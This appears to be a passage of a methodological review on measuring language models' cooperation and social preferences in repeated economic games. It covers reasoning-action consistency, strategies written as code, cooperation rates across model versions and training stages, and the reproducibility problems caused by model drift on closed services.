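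With the payoffs used (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 otherwise), cooperating with a grim-trigger opponent earns at least as much as defecting if the chance of another round is at least 50%. A selfish player should therefore be willing to cooperate with such an opponent when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10% or 25%, and should defect when it is 75%. Gemini cooperated 85% of the time in the 10% tournament, 77% in the 25% tournament and 2% in the 75% tournament, where 146 of its 148 coded rationales referred to the game's length. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time in the 75% tournament, and only 3 of its 10 coded rationales referred to length. In one rationale, it correctly cited the 75% chance of ending but wrongly concluded that it should cooperate to build trust.

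The link within each tournament is less clear. At a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the decisions whose rationales mentioned match length and 82% of the others. In a 10% tournament that kept adding a random player, it cooperated in 93% and 14%, respectively. The history of play probably explains part of this. After a long run of mutual defection, a model keeps defecting, and it has plenty to write about its opponent but little reason to discuss the future. It is also unclear how common mentions of length were, since they appear in 95% of Gemini's rationales in one published table but 70% according to the counts in another.

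Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' stated reasons produce their choices. They point out that after an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their rationale was coded as modeling the opponent, and never when it wasn't. But under the looser definition of modeling, a rationale counts if it gives the opponent's last defection as the reason to defect, so the coding itself creates some of the link between modeling and retaliation.

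The better evidence comes from mistakes. In the 75% tournament, Gemini once cooperated after calculating that the match would last four rounds on average, when the right answer was 1.33. This was its only cooperative move among the 146 decisions that referred to match length. A four-round average implies a 75% chance of another round, at which cooperation can be worthwhile, so the move followed from the wrong number. In another match, an OpenAI model cooperated after writing that both players had always done so, although the opponent had just defected. These cases suggest that the reasoning affected the move, but two examples can't rule out that a model already inclined to cooperate produced a mistake that justified cooperating.

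### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

A model's play may differ from its stated reasoning because its conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning or because its action doesn't follow from the conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two mismatches separately in Texas Hold'em poker with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

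The models almost always carried out the conclusions they stated. When the prompt required a labeled decision line before the action, the action differed from that line in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini and 1.4% for DeepSeek. These low rates aren't very surprising, since the action came right after the decision line. When a program instead looked for phrases such as "should raise" in the free text, the apparent mismatch rate was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Most of these mismatches were the program's errors, because a model often mentions an option before rejecting it. Researchers who code rationales in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same mistake with "I could cooperate".

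To check the earlier step, Wang had the models write their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule for comparing the two, and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the price, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance against a price of 16.7% and restated the rule, which required a raise, but it called because its hand was "marginal".

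| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that could be classified | 653 | 466 |
| Inaccurate estimate of the chance of winning | 38% | 52% |
| Decision contradicts the stated rule | 33% | 8% |
| Borderline case | 29% | 40% |
| Contradictions as a share of all parsed decisions | 11% | 3% |

In 99.5% of its contradictions, Haiku erred toward caution by declining a raise that the rule required. If it had trouble comparing two numbers, it would have made errors in both directions. In a separate run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

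However, the prompt supplied the rule, which is crude. Calling with a modest hand against several opponents can be sensible poker, so Haiku may have used knowledge that the rule leaves out. Even so, the rule it wrote down doesn't explain its play. The same format would work in a prisoner's dilemma, with labeled lines for the opponent's last move, the model's rule and its decision.

### Strategies that run as programs

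When a model writes its strategy as a program and the program plays the game, the play can't depart from the code. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked GPT-4o to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in words and then translate them into Python. For each of three prompt styles, they requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and they ran the strategies against each other in 1,000-round matches. Neutral strategies played almost exactly like cooperative ones, and both earned close to the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 per round against each other.

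The strategies depended on how the researchers asked for them. With the basic prompt, aggressive strategies earned 2.09 per round against cooperative ones, which earned 1.55. When GPT-4o first criticized and rewrote each strategy, the figures rose to 2.57 and 2.53, because the aggressive strategies cooperated more. Researchers therefore can't determine the strategy a model would write, or its cooperation rate, from a single prompt.

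The full version, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), checked whether the programs matched the requested attitudes. GPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperated in 26% of rounds against cooperative programs, which cooperated in 37%. This validates the attitudes on average, but doesn't check whether each program does what its description says. GPT-4o also translated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies into code, and the researchers fixed bugs by hand when the intention was clear. Some differences between text and code may therefore have come from the translation or the repairs.

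In the follow-up, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same model write both the description and the code. They collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for three group dilemmas. To compare the programs, they ran each one on every possible record of how many opponents cooperated in four-player games of up to seven rounds. This gave 5,461 situations, including ones that ordinary play might never reach.

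Models can turn the same stated attitude into quite different rules. In the public goods game, the strategies Claude wrote to serve the group cooperated in 68% of these situations, compared with 67% for GPT and 39% for Gemini. Gemini's typical strategy was close to cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated, while for Claude and GPT one cooperator was roughly enough.

Running the code is the best way to find out what a written strategy does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict from code alone whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when all the names in the code were scrambled.

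None of this shows that a model would follow its own program if it chose each move itself. Willis and colleagues used programs partly because earlier research had found that models choosing move by move could miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. A direct test would have a model write a program and then play scripted opponents round by round in fresh conversations. Running the program on the same histories would show how often the model's moves differ from its written strategy.

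### Stated principles and stated beliefs

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about 23 general principles and then gave them concrete choices in separate sessions. They measured the absolute difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed it. The difference averaged 0.62 for reciprocity and 0.20 for equality and fairness with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.29 and 0.25 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

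The reciprocity result is the most relevant to repeated games, but it rests on only four principles. Some pairs of questions also don't test the same thing. In one pair, the general question is whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, but in the matching choice the model plays a named character with a particular income. Other scenarios change the stakes. Someone who would sacrifice one life to save five might not sacrifice two, so a different answer there isn't a contradiction.

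A stated belief is easier to test because the game eventually shows whether it was accurate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then applied two tests that don't require knowing the model's utility function. First, the decision should give no information about the truth beyond what the stated probability gives. Second, as the stated probability of an outcome rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if that outcome occurs. In the paper's medical diagnosis tasks, the models failed the first test, though the strongest ones failed only slightly.

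The first test also works in games. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the opponent will cooperate in each of 100 histories, and the opponent cooperates in 70 of them. In a separate conversation, the model cooperates in 60 of these histories, and the opponent cooperates in 48 of those (80%). In the 40 where the model defects, the opponent cooperates in only 22 (55%). The model cooperates more often when the opponent is more likely to cooperate, so its play reflects information that the stated 70% leaves out. The second test is useless for a selfish player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because such a player defects whatever probability it states.

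The stakes may matter too. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences, unlike choices in a game where the payoffs are only numbers on a screen.

### Which explanation fits

When a model writes a rationale before its move, the move depends partly on that text, but the model might have made the same move without it. Researchers can test this by editing the rationale and checking whether the move changes. Wang describes earlier work by Lanham and colleagues that cut reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a researcher could change the rationale's figure for the chance that the game ends. Researchers can also swap the order of the options. If this changes the move and no rationale mentions the order, the rationales omit a cause of the move.

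The model may have had the right plan and carried it out badly. If so, it should sometimes defect after the opponent cooperates and sometimes cooperate after the opponent defects. In the 20-decision example, all four departures from tit-for-tat were cooperation after a defection, and four random slips would all follow defections only 0.3% of the time. That looks more like forgiveness than carelessness. If the model is misreading the record of play, restating the opponent's last move just before each decision should fix the problem.

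**The question and the game elicited different behavior.** This is the most likely explanation when the two prompts differ a lot, as they do in Gu and colleagues' study. Abels and colleagues found a similar gap between preference tests and games. To test this explanation, researchers can ask the question with the game's payoffs, history and wording, and see whether the gap closes. They should do this in a fresh conversation, because a model that has just stated a rule tends to stay consistent with it. Repeating the game with the statement left in the prompt measures how strong that tendency is.

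**The visible reasoning may differ from the real reasoning.** Some companies return only a summary of a model's reasoning, so researchers can't edit the original to test its effect. With an open-weight model, they can compare the full text with a summary of it, but even the full text may leave things out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, readings of the models' internal activity were more accurate than the models' own answers about both an opponent's hidden poker card and its strategy. For a closed model, the first of Yamin and colleagues' tests can still detect missing information, but not where it went missing.

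## What the estimates show for recent models and for alignment training

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* provides the largest set of estimates for recent models, covering 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates also depend on the models' partners and the mix of games, which complicates comparisons between models.

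The newest models in the dataset are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't cover the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 families. GPT-6 Luna played matching pennies in *Do Language Models Mix?*, but that game has no cooperative move.

### What goes into a cooperation rate

The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for seven of the models.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
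|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Each rate pools ten games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill that the diners split equally, and a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. Avoiding a crowded bar is different from cooperating with a partner who could exploit you, so the pooled rate doesn't measure any single preference.

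The models also had different partners. Nine of the more capable models, including the four most cooperative Claude models, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and they met each one once per game. The other 16 also played each other. As a result, after the first round, Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's partner. Opus itself cooperated 68% of the time in these rounds, and Haiku 37%. If Haiku had faced as much cooperation as Opus did and responded to it in the same way as before, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, which cuts the gap from 32 points to 17. This correction is rough, because some partners defected in response to Haiku's own defections. GPT-5 Nano would cooperate about 2% of the time with either set of partners, so it would still rank last.

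### Changes between versions

Among the cheaper models, which faced similar partners, the cooperation rate fell with each newer OpenAI model, from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across versions of Google's Flash model, from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 28.5% for version 2.5 and 56.8% for version 3. Each rate comes from more than 400 games.

The defection rate roughly doubles, from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 94% for GPT-5 Mini. According to the study, a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure is wrong. It is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini.

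Neither trend continues among the larger models. The cooperation rate was 53.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4, while Google's rate fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are less precise because each model played only 56 to 90 games.

The study also calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in the 25 cooperation rates, but randomly sorting the models into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Much of the difference comes from the four Claude models at the top, which, like some of the other models, faced only fixed strategies.

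### The announced last round

The prompts specified ten rounds, and cooperation in the first nine is weak evidence of concern for the partner. Two selfish players who reason backwards from the last round would defect throughout, but a selfish player who expects the partner to play tit-for-tat earns the most by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and no tenth rounds. GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop, from 47% to 1.5%, although the study treats this pattern as a trait of Google's newest models, which it calls "strategic exploiters". We would expect both models' results from a selfish player who hopes for reciprocity.

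Cooperation in the last round can't encourage future cooperation, so it reveals more about preferences than cooperation in earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% and 59% of last rounds, while people typically do so in 10% to 20%. In the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4, 5, 6 or 7. A player who expects the partner to cooperate should cooperate only if the player's weight w on the partner's payoff is above 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.57, respectively. The published rates pool the four versions, but separate last-round rates would put bounds on w.

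The study suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may not be reasoning backwards from the end. They may also be copying their partners. Opus's rate in round 10 is nearly the same as in round 9, as we would expect from a player that repeats its partner's last move in every round. An experimenter could test this by changing the last-round payoffs and keeping the history the same, since a model that only copies would not respond to the change.

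### What the reciprocity scores can separate

The study sorts models by how often they cooperate after each of the partner's moves. It classifies most of the Claude models as strict reciprocators, close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, close to grim trigger. The two groups differ mainly in how often they cooperate right after a defection. Gemini 3 Pro did so in about 5 of 181 cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 7 of 172, so the data hardly distinguish these two models.

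The measure also isn't suited to telling the two rules apart. They differ only once the partner starts cooperating again, and the published rates mix those rounds with rounds in which nobody had yet defected.

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected. It may seem to reward defection, but pooling rounds from different games could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model ignores its partner and cooperates 10% of the time in one game and 30% in another, with 100 rounds of each. If partners cooperate in 80 rounds of the first game and 20 of the second, the pooled rates are 14% after cooperation and 26% after defection. The same Llama model cooperated far more in Pal and colleagues' experiment, but that may partly reflect a preference for a label or position. We can therefore infer little about Llama's preferences from the two studies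 together.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides early evidence that it does. The study compared four models with reasoning counterparts in one-shot games, running each game 100 times per model.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given as dictator |
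|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses the same model with reasoning on and off, whereas GPT-4o and o1 differ in other ways too. Among the models that cooperated to begin with, Claude also changed the least.

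Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a public goods game in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and the last one in the published example is an instruction to ensure its self-interest, which may partly explain the drop.

A lower cooperation rate doesn't necessarily mean a more selfish model. As a dictator, o1 gave nothing in 16% of runs, and its average and standard deviation match giving half in all the others. So it split the money equally in about 84% of dictator games but cooperated in only 16% of prisoner's dilemmas. A player who dislikes inequality but expects the other to defect would do both. We would need o1's prediction of the other player's move to know whether reasoning changed its preferences or its expectations of the other player.

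In repeated public goods games, groups of four o1 players earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. The players were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so theory gives no clear prediction for these games.

Later results are mixed. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, reasoning moved Llama-3-70B and both larger Qwen2.5 models from full cooperation towards mutual defection when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. But in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reasoning barely changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without it and 39.3% with it) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% and 26.5%), and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3. The models without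 a reasoning mode in that study could also write text before choosing, which may explain the small gaps. The effect Li and Shirado found may therefore come from reasoning of any kind, and a reasoning mode may add little to it.

### Seven model families before and after training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Alignment training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by training that rewards preferred or correct answers. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three released versions of a model from each of seven open-weight families: the base model, the SFT version and a later version they call aligned. All were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games, and the prompt included either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

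Averaged over the six games with a cooperative action, showing more history reduced cooperation by 1.2 percentage points for base models, 8.1 for models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.9 for aligned models. Most of the extra decline therefore appeared with SFT. The difference between SFT and base models is somewhat uncertain, since its 95% interval only just excludes zero and one model family showed the opposite pattern. Training seems to strengthen the effect of history that *The Memory Curse* reported.

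With 40 rounds visible, the trained versions also cooperated less on average than the base models in all six games, but these averages combine increases and decreases. The table below shows cooperation in the public goods game, averaged over the four payoff settings.

| Family | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) | 98% | 38% | 30% |
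| Zephyr (from Mistral) | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (from Qwen3) | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Average | 58% | 38% | 37% |

The fall in the average comes entirely from the first three families. In the other four, cooperation rose from 28% for the base models to 47% for the aligned ones. The pattern also depends on the game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma framed as donations, the aligned model cooperated less than the base model in six of the seven families.

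The three base models at the top contributed almost every time, whether each unit returned 0.8 or 0.4 to the contributor. Players who care about payoffs would normally respond to that difference. SmolLM2's base model also made claims close to the minimum in the traveler's dilemma, where high claims are cooperative. A model that always picks the first option would behave the same way in both games if the prompts list cooperation and low claims first. SmolLM2's near-perfect cooperation may therefore not reflect a preference for cooperating.

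Near-perfect cooperation also affects the comparison between history lengths. If nobody defects, showing 40 rounds instead of 2 just adds more cooperative rounds, so nothing in the history would trigger a decline in cooperation.

The label "aligned" also covers several kinds of training, which affect cooperation differently. The final DeepSeekMath model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, while others learned from human preferences. In an extended comparison of Nemotron-Cascade across five games, with 40 rounds visible, reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered cooperation from 45% to 39%, and later training to follow instructions raised it to 53%.

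#### The future and the past

Liu and colleagues also gave the models fixed records of play and a goal of maximizing long-run points, and told them either that this was the last round or that another round was 99% likely. In the shared-resource game, the prospect of another round increased restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 in SFT models and 25 in aligned models. In the public goods game, it made almost no difference on average.

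Past play affected choices even in the last round of the public goods game, when contributing always costs the player money. Showing models the record of past play lowered contributions by 16 points for SFT models and 12 for aligned ones, although the effect varied widely between model families. Their last-round cooperation therefore seems to be partly a response to what others did before, which may also explain the Claude results.

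### The cooperative tendency in Llama-3-8B

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B by reading the network's prediction at each layer. In the base model, the probability of "Cooperate" relative to "Defect" rose to about 0.99 and stayed high through the final layer. In the instruction-tuned model, the probability rose similarly but fell to 0.39 at the final layer. They conclude that the tendency to cooperate comes from the initial training and that instruction tuning restrains it.

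This agrees with the fall in cooperation in Liu and colleagues' Tülu family, whose base model is the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. But the evidence from Llama-3-8B comes from constructed prompts, not from games the base model played. The prompts described a history of mutual defection, asked the model to think step by step, and used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The instruction-tuned model begins its continuation of such a prompt with "Please respond with your answer", not with either action word. The calculation ignores every other token and rescales the probabilities of the two action words to sum to one. A ratio of 99 to 1 between two very unlikely words may be weak evidence of what the model would choose.

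Both comparisons are also confounded by their prompts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told the model to maximize its own cumulative payoff, and Liu and colleagues set a long-run payoff goal in their repeated games. Training teaches a model to follow instructions, so a trained model may cooperate less because it follows these instructions more closely. A comparison of social preferences should use prompts that don't give the model a payoff goal.

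### Predicting people's choices

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well base models and their aligned versions predict people's choices in games. They gave 120 pairs of these models the rules and history of a game and read the probability each model assigned to the person's possible next moves. They scored each model by how strongly these probabilities correlated with the choices people made.

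| Human choices | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and matrix games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The aligned models predicted people's choices slightly better in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, but the base models predicted them much better from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment training makes models predict approved behavior, while people in long interactions also retaliate and bluff. The base models were still better when both versions had the same prompt format. The published p-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ is too small because its calculation assumes that the 235 comparisons are independent. The same pair of base and aligned models can appear in several kinds of games, and 97 of the comparisons involve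 Qwen models.

"Normative" has two senses in this argument. In the claim that training favors normative answers, it means cooperative and fair, but the supporting measurement is that aligned models' predictions are closer to Nash equilibrium in one-shot games. In a prisoner's dilemma, the fair answer is to cooperate and the equilibrium is to defect, so we can't infer from this result whether training moves a model's own play toward cooperation or defection. A model can also predict retaliation well without retaliating itself. The results are most useful for simulating people, where a base model looks like the better choice for repeated games and an aligned one for single decisions.

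### Why the rates are hard to compare

A change in cooperation rate after training could come from a change in choice precision alone. Take the earlier player with a weight of w = 0.3 on the other's payoff, who faces payoffs of 8 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when only one defects. Suppose training leaves w alone but raises κ, the scale that turns utility differences into score gaps, from 0.2 to 2. At a sampling temperature of 1, the cooperation rates are:

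| The player expects the other to | κ = 0.2 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 55% | 88% |
| Defect | 40% | 2% |

Training would appear to make this player more cooperative with cooperators and less cooperative with defectors, although its preferences haven't changed. Suppose the less precise model also has a 3-point bias in its raw scores towards the option listed first, which is cooperation. It would cooperate 96% of the time when it expects the other player to cooperate and 93% when it expects them to defect. It would then look like an unconditional altruist, as some of Liu and colleagues' base models do.

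Answer formats also make it hard to compare base and aligned models. Shapira and colleagues had to end each prompt with the start of a structured answer for the base models to complete. With simpler endings, the probability the base models put on the valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. Aligned models, however, are trained on prompts in a chat format. A researcher who gives each model its usual format changes the prompt along with the model, while using the same format for both means that at least one is tested in a format unfamiliar to it.

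Top-p can also magnify small differences. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, a score gap of 0.9 between two answers gives the favored one 78% of the draws, while a gap of 1.0 gives it all of them.

With open-weight models, researchers can avoid most of these problems by reading the scores directly. They should run each version in both formats, swap the options, and report how much probability falls on valid answers. If they also vary the payoffs, they can measure how much the scores change with each player's payoff and estimate w from the ratio of the two effects, which doesn't depend on κ. If a base model's scores hardly change with either payoff, its w can't be measured, and researchers should report that instead of presenting its cooperation rate as a preference.

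### Training a model towards a chosen preference

Researchers can also train a preference in deliberately. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen fine-tuned GPT-4o on small sets of synthetic examples derived from a utility function. One set described a selfish player. The other described a player who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. With a weight v on that question, the second player's utility is

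U = (1 − v) × own payoff + v × own payoff if both players took this action.

With the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 8 and defecting is worth 10 − 5v, so this player cooperates if v is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 8v and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates if v is above 0.625. The fine-tuned models' choices moved closer to those of the player they were trained to resemble.

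This shows that training can shift a model's play in a chosen direction. Ordinary alignment training isn't designed to produce a particular way of playing, so we have to measure its effect on w.

A change in a model's cooperation rate after training isn't enough to show that training changed how much weight the model puts on the other player's payoff. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos raised instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B's relative probability of "Cooperate" from 0 to 0.93 by changing one component of its internal activity, while keeping the payoffs in the prompt the same. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect by making the model favor the word "Cooperate". Researchers should therefore test the trained model with neutral labels and new payoffs. If training changed the preference, the model should give up more of its own payoff when the other player gains more from it.

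## Version changes and repeating a study on closed models

An estimate for a closed model describes what one company's service returned on certain dates. A researcher who sends the same prompts a year later may reach a different model, or the same model with different settings and filters.

| What changes | What a repeat would measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The company points a general model name at a new version | A different model | Request a dated snapshot |
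| The company withdraws the snapshot | Nothing, because the study can't run | Keep the raw replies |
| Behavior changes under the same snapshot name | The old name with new behavior | Repeat a few fixed games regularly |
| A default changes, such as reasoning effort | The same model at another setting | Set every setting explicitly |

### New models under old names, and withdrawn snapshots

Since October 8, 2026, anyone who requests Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google has received Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) notes that Google announced the switch in its changelog, but that the model's responses don't show it. In Facchini's experiment, models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The advantage for founders from elite universities was 0.41 standard deviations with the older Gemini and 0.61 with the newer one.

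Dated snapshots avoid this problem until the company withdraws them. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available on the service Facchini had used. The fourth was a GPT-4.1 snapshot. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut that snapshot down in January 2027, giving three months' notice although its stated policy is to give six. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model.

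Withdrawal can be much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how consistently models extract the structure of a prompt and finished its measurements on June 11, 2026. By August 17, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were unavailable. These were open models on a commercial host, so open weights don't protect a study if the researcher relies on someone else to run the model.

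Poor records are also an obstacle. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 69 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's services and partly succeeded with two. Eight of the studies didn't specify which model they used. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to commercial models.

### Different answers from the same snapshot

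Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found the clearest example by accident. He asked a dated GPT-4o snapshot whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, killing one person to save five. The model answered yes in 30.3% of 1,000 replies on March 5, 2026, and in 14% of 100 replies to the same prompt on March 14. An earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had found yes in 41.5% of replies from the same snapshot.

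It's less clear what changed. On March 14, 69% of the replies gave no clear answer and only 17% were a clear no, so the model may have become less willing to answer without changing its moral judgment. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the network. OpenAI's responses include a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced them, but Himmelreich didn't record it. The requests also used OpenAI's default sampling temperature, so a change to that default is another possible cause.

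Facchini's repeat of the GPT-4.1 audit used identical prompts and 5,400 calls per wave. In September 2025, the snapshot favored founders with French names over White American founders by 0.30 standard deviations, and a year later the gap was zero. The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37. A joint test of nine such effects gave p = 0.005, but no single change was significant after correcting for multiple tests and treating founder names, rather than calls, as the sample. A third wave five weeks later showed no further detectable change. The evidence for drift is therefore moderate. It also relies on the saved code to establish which model answered in 2025, because the model name returned with each reply wasn't logged in the first wave.

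Drift can change one part of a measure but not another. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, splits response bias into components, such as a pull towards the word "yes" or towards the option listed first. One component halved while a related one held steady, even though the model's name hadn't changed. The model also used its thinking mode in 59% of repeats at first and in 100% later, so the drift may partly reflect how often it reasoned. Similarly, a model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could start to forgive defection less often but still cooperate after mutual cooperation. The overall cooperation rate would not show this change in games where nobody defects.

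The route used to access a model can also affect results. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a GPT-4o snapshot to judge another model's answers and found a strong effect in May 2026, exactly zero effect in all eight runs in June, and a strong effect again on June 27. Liu attributes the changes to a silent update. But the requests went through resellers, and exact zeros in every run look more like a pipeline fault than a change in GPT-4o's preferences.

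### The missing repeats of economic games

These studies concern moral judgments, investment decisions and other tasks. Direct repeats of an economic game on the same snapshot of a closed model are hard to find, so we don't know how quickly an estimated strategy share or social preference goes out of date.

The closest study is *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026), which used a two-player chess variant where players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to estimate which of the opponent's pieces had royal status. In an earlier study, its estimates had been worse than giving every piece the same probability. They were worse again in new games with the original setup, with an excess error of 0.053.

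Joshi then compared the original setup with a rebuilt one on the same day and under the same model name. The rebuilt setup reduced the excess error by 0.043. The setups differed in six ways, so it is unknown which differences caused the reduction, but most of the original effect evidently depended on the researcher's software and settings. With the rebuilt setup, Gemini 3.7 did better than equal probabilities. The original finding therefore replicates, but it doesn't hold for the next model Joshi tested.

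### How much variation to expect without drift

Repeating a study requires a baseline for how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread indicates how small a change the study could detect.

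Changes in individual answers are a poor measure of whether a model's overall behavior has changed. When Huang sent GPT-5.6 Luna identical prompts 3 to 14 days apart, only 85.6% of the answers matched, but the model's average stance moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, accordingly propose that a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results.

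Some services hardly drift over a few weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' scores on different days. For presidential actions, the average difference between two days grew by 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap lengthened from 1 day to 25. For Mistral's chatbot, however, it grew from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single system change mid-month.

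### Testing for a change between two waves

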